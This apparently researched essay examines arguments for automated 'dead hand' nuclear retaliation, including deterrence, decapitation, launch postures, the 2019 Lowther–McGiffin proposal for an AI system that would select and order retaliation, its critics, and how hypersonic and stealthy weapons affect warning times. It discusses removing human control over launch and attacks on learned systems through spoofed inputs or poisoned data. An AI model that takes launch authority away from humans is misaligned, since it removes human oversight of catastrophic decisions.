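# Arguments for automated nuclear retaliation to strengthen deterrence

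## How nuclear retaliation is meant to work and how an attack could prevent it

Automated nuclear retaliation is nuclear retaliation that a machine orders when set conditions hold, with no further human decision. Some strategists argue that a state should build such a system so that an attacker could not prevent retaliation by killing the country's leaders or striking before they could decide. The Soviet Union built a similar but only partly automated system, Perimeter, during the Cold War, and in 2019 two American defense writers proposed a version based on artificial intelligence for the United States. Such systems are often called "dead hand" systems, a term that covers any arrangement meant to ensure retaliation after a state's leaders are dead or cut off. The argument for them is based on a weakness in how nuclear forces receive their orders.

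### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterring an attack means persuading the potential attacker that it would not be worthwhile. The Atlantic Council distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces an opponent that the attack would fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm the opponent would not accept even if the attack succeeded. Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on punishment because no existing defense can stop a large missile attack.

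Retaliation requires weapons that still work after an attack. Albert Wohlstetter made this point in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* in 1958, when many people judged the nuclear balance by counting bombers and rockets. He observed that one outdated bomb from an obsolete aircraft might destroy a great many modern jets and missiles. A large arsenal does not deter an enemy who can destroy it on the ground, so deterrence depends on the second strike, meaning retaliation with the forces that survive a nuclear attack.

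If two rivals both have a secure second strike, neither can attack without risking its own destruction. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes this condition, mutually assured destruction, as one in which each side *recognizes* that both can retaliate with unacceptable damage. Deterrence depends on this recognition, so it would weaken if one government came to believe it could strike without suffering retaliation, even if that belief were wrong.

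Surviving missiles are useless if nobody can order their crews to fire. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* therefore adds a second requirement, that centers of decision and a protected flow of information to and from them must also survive the attack. The case for automated retaliation rests on doubts that they would survive.

### From detection to order

Only the president can authorize the use of American nuclear weapons. *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (2019), by the former Pentagon official John Harvey, describes the steps that lead to that decision and carry it out. First, satellites detect the heat of rocket motors within minutes of a launch. Ground radars then detect the missiles in mid-flight, ten to twenty minutes after launch. The military requires two physically different kinds of sensor so that a fault in one is not mistaken for an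 attack. Staff in Colorado and elsewhere use the data to estimate the attack's size and nature, and officers connect the president to senior advisers in an emergency conference.

If the president decides to retaliate, the order goes to a small "first tier" of recipients. The recipient could be the secretary of defense, the colonel on duty in the Pentagon's command center, or an officer aboard an airborne command post. From there the order travels as an authenticated message to missile crews, bomber bases and submarines at sea. The system must then keep control of any surviving forces, including the ability to order them to stop.

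A Russian intercontinental missile takes about thirty minutes to reach the United States, but most of that time is taken up by steps other than the president's decision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative calculates that a president who wants to launch the country's land-based missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them has two to three minutes at best to weigh the options. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites analysts who put it at less than ten. Both estimates apply only if the president means to fire before the warheads land. If the president waits, the chain of command needed to order retaliation might not survive the attack.

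An attacker could disrupt retaliation at several points. Missile silos do not move, so accurate warheads can destroy them, whereas submarines at sea are much harder to find. Anti-satellite weapons could disable sensors in space. Hacking could disrupt communications, as could the electromagnetic pulse of a high-altitude nuclear explosion, which damages electronics over a wide area. Communications might also fail before the war turns nuclear. Harvey points out that some satellites carry both ordinary military traffic and nuclear orders, so an attack meant to hamper conventional forces would degrade the nuclear links too.

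Such an attack could be worth making even if it did not prevent retaliation completely. According to an essay published by the Institute for Security and Technology (2024), American Cold War planners expected strikes on Washington, the telephone network, the power grid and command centers. The purpose would have been to make the American response "ragged", and so less devastating than one from an undamaged force.

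Leaders are the hardest part of the retaliation system to protect. According to Harvey, the Cold War scenario that left a president the least time to decide was a quiet submarine near the east coast firing a low-flying cruise missile at Washington, followed immediately by an attack on the silos. There might have been no warning. Harvey writes that "we never adequately solved this problem."

### Decapitation

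A decapitation strike aims to prevent retaliation by killing the leaders or cutting their links to the nuclear forces. A disarming strike targets the weapons instead, and it has to find and destroy nearly all of them, including the submarines, because a handful of surviving warheads can still destroy cities. Decapitation requires hitting a much smaller number of people, command posts and transmitters.

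In his classic 1981 article "Nuclear Decapitation", John Steinbruner, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, wrote that decapitation, an attack that disables the enemy's command system, is "probably the only imaginable route to decisive victory in nuclear war" (quoted by the former Pentagon policy chief Eric Edelman in *The Three-Body Problem*, 2026). Steinbruner considered the vulnerability of command the most significant problem of modern strategic forces. In *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems* (1986), he argued that substantial numbers of individual weapons would probably survive a dedicated attack, but the organizations that manage them would not. Estimates of the share of either superpower's arsenal that could incapacitate the other's command system ranged from 1 to 5 percent, and he thought 1 percent was likely enough.

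Those percentages refer to the arsenals of the 1980s, which were several times larger than today's, so they do not carry over directly. Incapacitating a command system also does not necessarily prevent retaliation, because working missiles and living crews remain. The attacker has to be confident that none of those crews will receive a launch order from somewhere or already have the authority to launch. Steinbruner stressed that military organizations change in a crisis in ways that no one can fully know in advance, which is a reason to fear crises but also a reason for an attacker to doubt the plan.

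Experts disagree about how serious the danger is today. Edelman believes it has returned after decades of neglect. He points to Russian and Chinese anti-satellite tests, reports that Russia may put a nuclear weapon in orbit, and a 2021 Chinese test of a weapon that travels part of the way around the Earth before descending. He grants that none of this proves an intention to attack and that an attack may be unlikely. He also acknowledges that James Acton, another specialist in nuclear command, argued in 2025 that the threat to American command systems is manageable. Edelman also worries that Russia and China will draw the wrong lesson from Israel's killing of Hezbollah leaders and Iranian commanders. Those killings are weak evidence either way, since neither Hezbollah nor Iran had nuclear forces waiting for an order.

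### When to fire

A state that fears losing its weapons or its leaders can try to launch before the first warheads explode, launch once they have exploded, or absorb the whole attack and then retaliate.

Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack but before its warheads arrive. This saves the silo missiles, but a leader would have to start a nuclear war based on instruments alone, with missiles that, unlike bombers, cannot be recalled. Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2019) show decades of unease about this within the American government. In 1979 William Odom, then on the White House national security staff, wrote that warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that the silos were under attack, and that the retaliating missiles would hit empty Soviet silos anyway. A Carter administration critique argued that policy should not require a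 president to decide in a few minutes, even though a president could. In November 1979 the North American air defense command received a false warning of a Soviet attack.

Harold Brown, later Carter's defense secretary, defended the posture in 1970, arguing that it would make an attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive." The Congressional Research Service (2024) reports that others see nothing inherently dangerous in having the option, because the president can always decline to use it and wait for better information.

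The Carnegie Endowment (2019) sorts the possible outcomes by whether the attack is real and whether the president launches at once. If the alarm is false, holding back results in a close call, while launching means the United States has started a nuclear war by mistake. If the attack is real, launching uses the missiles before they can be destroyed, while holding back risks losing them. The president must choose without knowing whether the attack is real, so the value of launch on warning depends on how often alarms are false and how much the lost missiles would have mattered.

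Waiting for the first detonations before retaliating removes most of the doubt about whether an attack is real. Many writers call this launch under attack, but the term is used inconsistently. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it identically to launch on warning, while Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of the posture, reported that Strategic Air Command used it for a response delayed until there was confirmation. This posture requires someone with authority to be alive and able to communicate during the attack, when the first warhead may well have hit the capital.

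A leader who rides out the attack gives up the silo missiles and gains time, perhaps hours or days, to learn who attacked, what is left and how to respond sensibly. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, apparently preferred riding it out. A witness recalled him telling an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning, even if it had to have 10,000 missiles to make sure enough survived. Harvey thinks riding out an attack has become easier since the Cold War. American land-based missiles now carry one warhead each, which makes them less attractive targets, and a growing share of the country's warheads is on submarines. In 2013 President Obama directed the Pentagon to look for ways to rely less on launching under attack, while keeping the ability to do it.

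Riding out an attack also depends on the command system more than any other posture does. Edelman recounts that in the 1970s, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger wanted a reserve force that the president could hold back from the initial retaliation. Air Force target planners resisted because they did not trust the existing communications to manage such a force.

A machine could replace the leader at any of these points, but its task would depend on which. Under launch on warning, it would be needed because time was short, and it would have to determine whether an attack was on its way. After the detonations, it would be needed because no leader remained, and it would have to confirm that nuclear weapons had gone off and that nobody was left to decide. An argument for automating retaliation after the detonations does not necessarily support automating launch on warning.

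### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always fire when the legitimate authority orders it and never fire otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the conflict between these two demands the "always/never dilemma". In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Scott Sagan, also a political scientist, says that political leaders have in effect asked military commands to do the impossible. Specialists call the "always" side positive control and the "never" side negative control.

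Measures that help prevent wrongful launches (negative control) tend to make it harder to ensure that ordered launches happen (positive control), and vice versa. Requiring two people to be present for any work on a warhead guards against misuse but adds a step. Giving commanders launch authority in advance guards against decapitation but increases the number of people who could launch wrongly. Giles David Arceneaux, who studies command systems, argues that states which delegate early in a crisis endanger stability. Steinbruner wrote that negative control dominates in peacetime, but that keeping it unchanged in a grave crisis leaves the forces open to defeat through the destruction of their central command. Armed forces therefore shift toward positive control as danger rises, which is also when people are most likely to believe a false alarm.

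Automated retaliation goes a long way toward "always" because it doesn't depend on a person who might be dead, unreachable or too slow. It also means nobody can refuse to launch when refusing would be right.

### Rules, learning and who decides

"Automated" can describe very different systems. A rule-based system follows if-then instructions written by people. For example, it might send the launch order if sensors register a nuclear explosion on home territory and the national command post does not answer for thirty minutes. Engineers can read such a rule and test its branches. Horowitz and colleagues note that such systems have been used for decades in airliners, power plants and parts of nuclear operations. They work well in predictable settings but often perform badly in situations their designers did not foresee.

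A learned system extracts its own patterns from data. It can handle inputs too varied for anyone to write rules about, such as a mass of ambiguous radar and intelligence reports, but nobody wrote its criteria and engineers cannot easily inspect them. Horowitz and colleagues list further weaknesses: carefully crafted false inputs can make the system give wrong answers with high confidence, and an adversary who corrupts its training data can cause it to learn the wrong patterns. In 2019 they judged such systems too immature to run high-risk tasks without human control. AI has advanced greatly since then, but in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), the retired general Jack Shanahan still considered large language models too brittle and opaque for the intelligence analysis behind nuclear decisions. Better models will not make up for the lack of real attacks in the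 data. No one has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on the United States, so a system meant to recognize one would have to learn from tests, simulations and false alarms.

Automated systems also differ in whether they inform a decision, by flagging a launch, estimating where warheads will fall or drafting options, or make it by sending the order. Governments have mostly drawn the line between these two uses. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi made a non-binding agreement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in March 2025 the head of US Strategic Command told senators that AI would "remain subordinate" to human authority. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its formal decision procedures.

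Keeping a human in the launch decision is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because people defer to machines they have come to trust. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, operators of the Patriot air defense system had the final say over firing, but they still relied on their automated radars and shot down two friendly aircraft. A president with three minutes to decide and a display showing an attack with high confidence might be a decision-maker in name only. Human control still matters, though, because a person who can refuse to launch sometimes will.

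Horowitz and colleagues expect governments to be most drawn to automation when they doubt that their second-strike forces would survive an attack. A state confident in its forces, as they consider the United States to be, would gain little from a faster or more automatic response and could lose a great deal in an accident.

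## The 2019 proposal for an American automated retaliation system

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" that the United States might need a machine able to order nuclear retaliation. Lowther taught courses on nuclear command for the Air Force, and McGiffin was an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology. The article appeared on the defense commentary site War on the Rocks, and the Air Force's Air University reposted it. Despite the title, they write only that the country "may need to develop" an automated response system based on artificial intelligence. They offer this as one of four ways to address attack-time compression, their term for the shrinking time between detecting an attack and being hit by it.

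### The argument

Lowther and McGiffin do not number their premises, but the argument needs four.

1. New weapons cut warning time. Soviet bombers in the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut that to about thirty minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about fifteen. Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer, Rich Moore, who says a hypersonic cruise missile, which can fly at five times the speed of sound, might leave six minutes between launch and impact. Russia's stealthy cruise missiles are slower, but they fly low and on winding routes that radar has trouble following.
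2. The American command system may not keep up. It has to detect an attack, decide on a response and direct the forces, and much of it dates from the Cold War. In peacetime it uses a full range of communications, known as the "thick line". After an attack it would depend on a sparser "thin line" built to survive. Lowther and McGiffin doubt that the assumptions behind this arrangement still hold, since cruise missiles might destroy key parts of the command system before the main attack.
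3. An adversary who sees this may attack. Lowther and McGiffin think that time compression is weakening adversaries' belief that they cannot destroy the United States by surprise, prevent retaliation or cut the leaders off from their forces. They add that American intelligence did not foresee Russia's invasion of Crimea, so Washington should expect to be surprised again.
4. Responses chosen in advance and executed by a machine would restore certainty. The president would decide beforehand how to answer each kind of attack. Artificial intelligence would then detect the attack, select the appropriate response from the approved list and direct the forces to carry it out.

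### The three other options

Before turning to artificial intelligence, Lowther and McGiffin consider a stronger second strike. The United States could build forces that survive a surprise attack well enough for the president to wait until it is over before deciding what to do. New missiles might go on trucks and trains, for example, instead of into the existing silos. They object that the country would have to accept many American deaths in the first strike, possibly the loss of its leaders, and damage to both the arsenal and the command system. The approach would also require a "rather radical change" to a modernization plan expected to cost $494 billion over ten years. They still say a stronger second strike could deter an adversary by persuading it that the new weapons give too little advantage to justify an attack.

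Preemption would mean striking first once intelligence showed that an enemy was about to attack. It would require spending on surveillance and reconnaissance, and a policy that let a president start a nuclear war based on the resulting intelligence. Lowther and McGiffin call this "antithetical to American values", but they don't quite rule it out because they think it may be more acceptable than the destruction of American society.

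The United States could also put its adversaries under the same time pressure by fielding missiles near their borders or coasts, including nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines. This is meant to make the situation intolerable for both sides so that they negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin say this approach led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. They concede that fear of a surprise attack can be destabilizing, but they object mainly that one holdout, such as China, could make arms control unworkable and start a race for the ability to strike first.

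### A machine that selects the response

The remaining option is a command system based on artificial intelligence. Lowther and McGiffin's model for it is Knowledge-directed Artificial Intelligence Reasoning Over Schemas, a program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Such a system would put together the events of an attack, their timing and their context, and quickly produce a response.

Lowther and McGiffin describe Perimeter, the Soviet system, as roughly a dead man's switch, which does one fixed thing when its operator stops responding. Soviet leaders would activate it only if they feared losing control of their forces, and it would then launch what was left of the arsenal. The proposed American system would be "far more" than such a switch because it would assess the incoming attack and determine the response itself. Presumably it would respond differently to a single missile than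 to an attack on every silo.

The name "dead hand" fits the proposal badly, because attack-time compression mainly affects leaders who are alive but have too little time to decide. A machine meant to solve that problem would have to launch on warning. Lowther and McGiffin want the machine for its speed, although they also mention decapitation and the confusion after a first strike.

Lowther and McGiffin don't specify what evidence the system would need before firing, or whether a president who was alive and reachable could stop it. They are also inconsistent about how much it would decide. Early in the article, the system "detects, decides, and directs". Later they write that artificial intelligence is "perhaps best poised to assist humans" in detecting an attack and selecting a planned option, and that this may ease the time pressure only "to a small degree". The program AlphaGo Zero mastered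 the board game Go by playing it repeatedly. Because nuclear war allows no such repetition, they conclude that a general system that learns may be far harder to design than a narrow one that chooses among planned options.

They also warn that artificial intelligence is "no panacea", that its failures are "numerous", and that readers should not dismiss experts who fear that designers will lose control of it. They write that whether the United States builds the system, picks another option or does something else entirely "is not our primary concern". They mainly want both supporters and opponents of nuclear modernization to accept that replacing old missiles with new ones would not give a president more time.

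### The reception

Most published responses were hostile, but the critics did not all reject the same premises. In *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) reported on the article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about two weeks after it appeared. He listed all four options and judged that Lowther and McGiffin "clearly appear to favor" the one based on artificial intelligence. He also noted that their system would not necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion before launching.

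Michael Horowitz, who has studied automation and nuclear stability, gave Field the main objections. One was automation bias, the tendency to defer to machines, which the Patriot crews showed in Iraq. Field described an experiment with pilots who had said they would not believe an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In the simulator they believed it anyway, and afterwards they reported corroborating evidence that had not existed. Horowitz feared that the next officer to receive a false missile warning would also defer to the machine, or that no officer would be there to judge it. He also doubted that Washington would want the system, because it was confident in its ability to launch a second strike. Field noted Lowther and McGiffin's reply that a second strike comes only after a country has already been hit.

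O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, denied that Russia's new weapons had changed the strategic balance, and argued that even if they had, automation would not help. A Go player can see every stone on the board, but an automated retaliation system would depend on sensors and communication links. In a crisis, an enemy has every incentive to feed American sensors false data, and once fighting starts it may destroy both the sensors and the links. People would struggle with this too, but O'Brien questioned whether a machine designed to tolerate bad and missing data would solve the problem any better than the people it replaced.

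O'Brien thought artificial intelligence would be invaluable in a crisis if it could connect pieces of intelligence in time. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. Its analysts did not connect this evidence until January 1963, after the missile crisis, during which American commanders had been planning to bomb and invade the island. O'Brien thought the launch decision should stay with people, who can be held accountable for it, and he preferred measures such as mobile command posts for keeping leaders in touch with their forces.

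In *Bad Idea*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, was more willing to accept the proposal's premises. It granted that Lowther and McGiffin might be right about the problem but rejected their solution. It cited false alarms in 1979 and 1983 that people had caught, and asked what confidence threshold a machine would have to meet before it fired. Amazon's facial recognition software had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots in a test. Amazon replied that the testers had used the default threshold of 80 percent instead of the 95 percent it recommended for law enforcement. Lowther and McGiffin had not proposed a threshold for launching nuclear weapons.

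Jack Shanahan, then the director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, had read the article too. According to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019), he told a conference in September that his "immediate answer is 'No. We do not.'" He called himself one of the department's strongest proponents of artificial intelligence, but said nuclear command was the one area where he hesitated. His center had no part in modernizing nuclear command. He objected partly because the technology was immature. In 2025 he expected artificial intelligence to match or exceed people at more and more national security work, but he still held that the decision to launch must remain a human one.

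Many specialists wanted a role for artificial intelligence that stopped short of a dead hand. The United States had explored such a role before. According to CSIS, a late-1980s research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment used the artificial intelligence of the day to turn intelligence data into plans for striking Soviet missile launchers. The plans would have gone to bombers with human crews.

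Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, made the fullest case for using AI in supporting roles. They rejected the dead hand but disliked the mockery of the article, which they took as a sign of a serious debate inside the government. Estimates of the number of component systems in American nuclear command ranged from 107 to 240. Reiner and Wehsener identified about 99 of them from open sources, interviewed specialists, and concluded that about 39 percent were plausible candidates for deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI. That share of the highest estimate is more than 93 systems. The candidates included routine work such as signal processing and radio communications, and none of the designers they spoke to had told them of plans to use deep learning in these systems. They worried that errors might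 compound if many such components fed information to one another.

### Lowther's reply

Lowther (2019) answered the early critics on October 4 in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*. He complained that they had made a straw man of the article and "burned [it] at the stake for heresy". He said that he and McGiffin had chosen a provocative title to attract readers to a neglected subject, and that they had offered artificial intelligence as only one of four possibilities.

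The complaint is about half fair. Jokes about giving nuclear weapons to an Amazon Echo did not engage with the argument. But Field had listed all four options, and O'Brien had said the authors wanted the United States to "consider" the system. The article also puts forward the automated system in its opening paragraphs, well before the alternatives.

Lowther conceded little on the substance. He wrote that even a modernized command system might not survive hypersonic weapons, cyberattacks and electromagnetic pulse. He could easily imagine time pressure changing the sequence of detect, decide and direct into "decide-detect-direct", with artificial intelligence playing a part. The president would choose the responses before any attack, so that detecting one could lead straight to the order. The president would still make the decision, but without knowing the circumstances of the attack or whether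 the attack the machine later detects is real.

Lowther also objected that skeptics expect artificial intelligence to be right 100 percent of the time, when people make mistakes because of stress, groupthink and bias. He argued that the United States had avoided nuclear miscalculation through layers of safeguards, not perfect individuals, and that any artificial intelligence would need layers as well. He is right that an automated system's error rate should be compared with that of the existing system. But people are some of the existing safeguards, and he did not explain what would replace them.

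He refused to assume that the technology's limits in 2019 would still apply in one, five or ten years, and later developments have supported him. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, write that recent advances could easily make automated launch seem technically credible. They cite the 2019 proposal but think NATO countries should avoid such systems because of the risks of malfunction, hacking, automation bias and escalation. Lowther and McGiffin have kept their position, and returned to War on the Rocks in March 2024 with "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever".

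### Official positions in late 2026

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed human control over nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists statements by the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, and none by Israel or North Korea. In one of the most specific statements, the Trump administration reaffirmed in May 2026 that a human would remain in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Russia reported more loosely that human judgment plays a decisive role. China joined the United States in a 2024 statement on human control, but Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he "wouldn't call it an agreement". These are all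 political statements, and Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (November 2026) notes that governments have not formally committed to renounce launch decisions by artificial intelligence. They have not agreed on definitions either, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026).

The American law most directly relevant to the 2019 proposal is Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. It declares a national policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in executing the president's nuclear decisions. The section contains no ban or penalty. Under decide-detect-direct, a government could claim to have kept its promise of human control because a president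 would have made the decision in advance. But a machine that sent the launch order with no further human action would still violate the principle in Section 1638. Congress may add a broader rule. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, reported in June that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the next defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force generally. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*.

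## Whether faster weapons leave too little time to retaliate

The case for automated retaliation begins with the claim that new weapons leave a president too little time to respond. Lowther and McGiffin cite six minutes as the time a hypersonic cruise missile takes from launch to impact. Near the end of their article, they write that a president "may have, at most, six minutes to make a decision", but detecting the missile, assembling advisers and getting an order to the forces would use up some of that time. These steps may leave the president no time to decide.

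### How much time each attack leaves

The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates that a president would have two or three minutes to decide during a thirty-minute missile flight. That leaves about 27 minutes for everything else, from the first detection to the American missiles leaving their silos. The Congressional Research Service's figure of less than ten minutes for the decision implies at least 20 for the other steps. Subtracting 20 and 27 minutes from each flight time gives a rough range for how long the president would have to decide.

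| Attack | Launch to impact | Left if other steps take 20 minutes | Left if other steps take 27 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile | About 30 minutes | About 10 minutes | About 3 minutes |
| Submarine-launched ballistic missile | About 15 minutes | None (5 short) | None (12 short) |
| Hypersonic cruise missile fired from nearby | About 6 minutes | None (14 short) | None (21 short) |
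| Stealthy cruise missile that no sensor detects | Under an hour to several hours, depending on distance | None before the explosion | None before the explosion |

The other steps would probably go faster in a shorter attack. Radars would pick up a ballistic missile from a nearby submarine sooner, and officers could cut the conference short. If those steps took ten minutes in total, a submarine-launched ballistic missile would leave the president five minutes and a hypersonic cruise missile would still leave none. The hypersonic missile could therefore take away a few minutes that mattered. But a president facing a submarine close to the coast had little or no time to launch on warning during the Cold War either.

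A six-minute flight time also limits what the attacker can hit. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers roughly 550 kilometers in that time. A missile launched from a submarine in the Atlantic could reach Washington, but most American silos are on the northern plains, about 1,000 kilometers or more from the sea. A six-minute attack therefore threatens leaders and coastal bases much more than it threatens the silo missiles.

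An automated system would save the minutes that people spend conferring and deciding, but it would not make satellites detect a launch sooner or missiles leave their silos faster. It would also have trouble meeting the American requirement that two physically different kinds of sensor confirm an attack. With a missile six minutes away, the system might have to launch before a second kind of sensor had confirmed the attack.

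### The Russian weapons

Avangard, one of the new Russian weapons O'Brien examined, is a vehicle that a large rocket carries up and releases. It then glides through the upper atmosphere and can maneuver on the way. O'Brien argued that a glider is slower than a traditional intercontinental missile over a long flight, so leaders would have more warning and bombers would have longer to take off. The president would not know where the gliders would land but would probably know how many were coming, and so how large the attack was.

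He was partly right about the speed. Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, simulated a glider based on an American test vehicle and a ballistic warhead of the same mass, both launched on the same type of rocket. A ballistic missile usually follows a high arc that climbs more than 1,000 kilometers, but it can also fly a flatter and shorter "depressed" path. The glider was slower than a missile on the flatter path and modestly faster than one on the high arc. Drag slows the glider, and one that starts at 6 kilometers per second loses half its speed over 6,000 kilometers. Its lead over a missile on the high arc should therefore shrink with distance. Avangard's base is more than 9,000 kilometers from Washington, a little farther than the longest flights in the comparison. If Russia wanted shorter flight times, it could try flattening the paths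 of ordinary ballistic missiles.

Satellites can detect the rocket that launches a glider as easily as they detect any other large missile. They can then detect the glider itself, because friction with the air makes it glow in the infrared. Tracy and Wright calculated that the older American warning satellites could detect a typical glider for the first 19 minutes of its glide, and that newer ones could detect it for nearly the whole glide. They concluded that gliders are unlikely to shorten response times meaningfully.

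A hypersonic glider flies so low that the curve of the Earth hides it from ground radar until it is a few hundred kilometers away, perhaps two minutes from impact. Radar would therefore confirm a satellite warning too late to be useful. The president would have about as much time to decide as before, but would be less certain about what was coming.

Avangard is also a small force. Russia is deploying it on a few converted Soviet-era missiles in two regiments, according to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The second regiment reportedly finished rearming in December 2023, but construction there was still under way in March 2026. Russia claims that Avangard flies at more than 20 times the speed of sound, but *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (Cole, 2026) points out that nobody has independently verified this.

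Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, is a much weaker example for the argument about time. O'Brien observed that it cannot reach Strategic Command's headquarters at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, and would be unlikely to get far enough up the Chesapeake to threaten leaders in Washington. It could destroy a submarine base, but not submarines already at sea. It is also slow. According to 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Russian newspaper Izvestia, Poseidon travels at 110 to 130 kilometers an hour. At that speed it would need more than three days to cover its reported range of 10,000 kilometers. A Russian analyst quoted in the article suggests that it could wait in the ocean for a signal, which would shorten the trip. But Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, describes it as a second-strike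 weapon, meant for use after the first exchange of a nuclear war.

In November 2025 Putin announced that Poseidon was ready for deployment. Kristensen and colleagues did not believe it was operational as of March 2026. Russian military blogs reported that the *Khabarovsk*, the first of a new class of submarines designed to carry it, put to sea on August 17, 2026. Experts cited by ifeng (凤凰网) expect the first patrols before 2030.

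The premise is strongest for cruise missiles. O'Brien accepted that a submarine off the coast could fire missiles at Washington that radar would struggle to find, but he said this problem had existed for decades. During the Cold War, potentially dozens of attack submarines could have done this, and the United States responded by dispersing its leaders among fixed and mobile sites. He made the same point about Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that the 2019 proposal does not name. It could approach from directions that air defense radars do not easily monitor, but it is otherwise about as hard to detect as other cruise missiles, and it flies slowly over thousands of miles. Its first successful long-endurance test appears to have come in October 2025, after years of failures.

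Russia already fields both kinds of cruise missile that the proposal names. Many types of Russian ships and submarines carry Kalibr, which has a range of 2,500 kilometers, and Kristensen and colleagues think a nuclear version has probably reached some attack submarines. Russia is also equipping its bombers with the nuclear Kh-102. It has fired conventional versions of both missiles at Ukraine.

O'Brien's list left out the hypersonic cruise missile, the source of the six-minute figure. In 2019 Lowther and McGiffin described such missiles as still in development. Russia first used one, Zircon, against Ukraine in February 2024, and the following month it fired two at Kyiv in a strike that Cole says targeted "decision-making centers". The *Perm*, a submarine commissioned in March 2025, is the first of its class to carry Zircon. Hypersonic speed matters over regional distances because the alternatives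 are aircraft and cruise missiles that are many times slower, as Breaking Defense (2021) noted in an article on Tracy and Wright's study. The six-minute attack is more plausible now than when the proposal appeared.

Lowther and McGiffin also blame Chinese modernization but do not name a Chinese weapon. Tracy and Wright's comparison of flight times also applies to gliders launched from China. The weapon China tested in 2021, which travels part of the way around the Earth, is a concern mainly because it could approach from an unexpected direction.

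O'Brien argued that Russia built its new weapons to get past American missile defenses, as Putin has said openly. Kristensen and colleagues report that Russian leaders have long believed those defenses could one day undermine Russia's ability to retaliate. This motive makes it less likely that Russia built the weapons for a surprise attack, although it could still use them for one.

### Launching in time and retaliating at all

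If a president could not order a launch before the first warhead landed, the United States would risk losing its silo missiles and any bombers still on the ground. It could still retaliate, because submarines at sea can fire hours or days later. To prevent retaliation altogether, the attacker would also have to destroy the submarines, or kill or cut off everyone who could lawfully order them to fire. A shorter flight time does none of this. Lowther and McGiffin's own first alternative is to absorb a surprise attack before deciding on a response, which assumes that retaliation would still be possible.

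A faster missile makes a decapitation strike more likely to kill the president, because thirty minutes might be enough time to get the president out of Washington and six minutes almost certainly would not be. But successors may be elsewhere, and a break in communications would only delay retaliation unless it lasted.

Lowther and McGiffin expect cruise missiles to hit command posts ahead of the main strike. If one destroyed Washington just as Russia launched its intercontinental missiles, the silos would survive for another thirty minutes, but the president would be dead and the successor might not yet know it. A machine could launch the silo missiles during that half hour. Russia could hit Washington and the silos at the same time by launching the intercontinental missiles earlier, but satellites would then detect them and Washington would have its usual warning. Even if the attack killed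 the president, the machine would add only the silo missiles to the retaliation, because the submarines could still retaliate without it.

### Attacks that no sensor detects

A stealthy cruise missile might leave a president no time to respond, but a faster decision would not help. If satellites and radars miss the missile, the machine that Lowther and McGiffin propose would have nothing to assess either. Artificial intelligence might help by picking out faint tracks in radar data that people overlook, but this would also give the president more time, which would weaken the case for leaving the president out of the decision.

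An automated system that waited for sensors to register nuclear explosions would still work if the incoming attack went undetected. But it would not need to act nearly as quickly, and the six-minute missile would matter only as one way of killing the leaders.

### Advanced AI and the fear of decapitation

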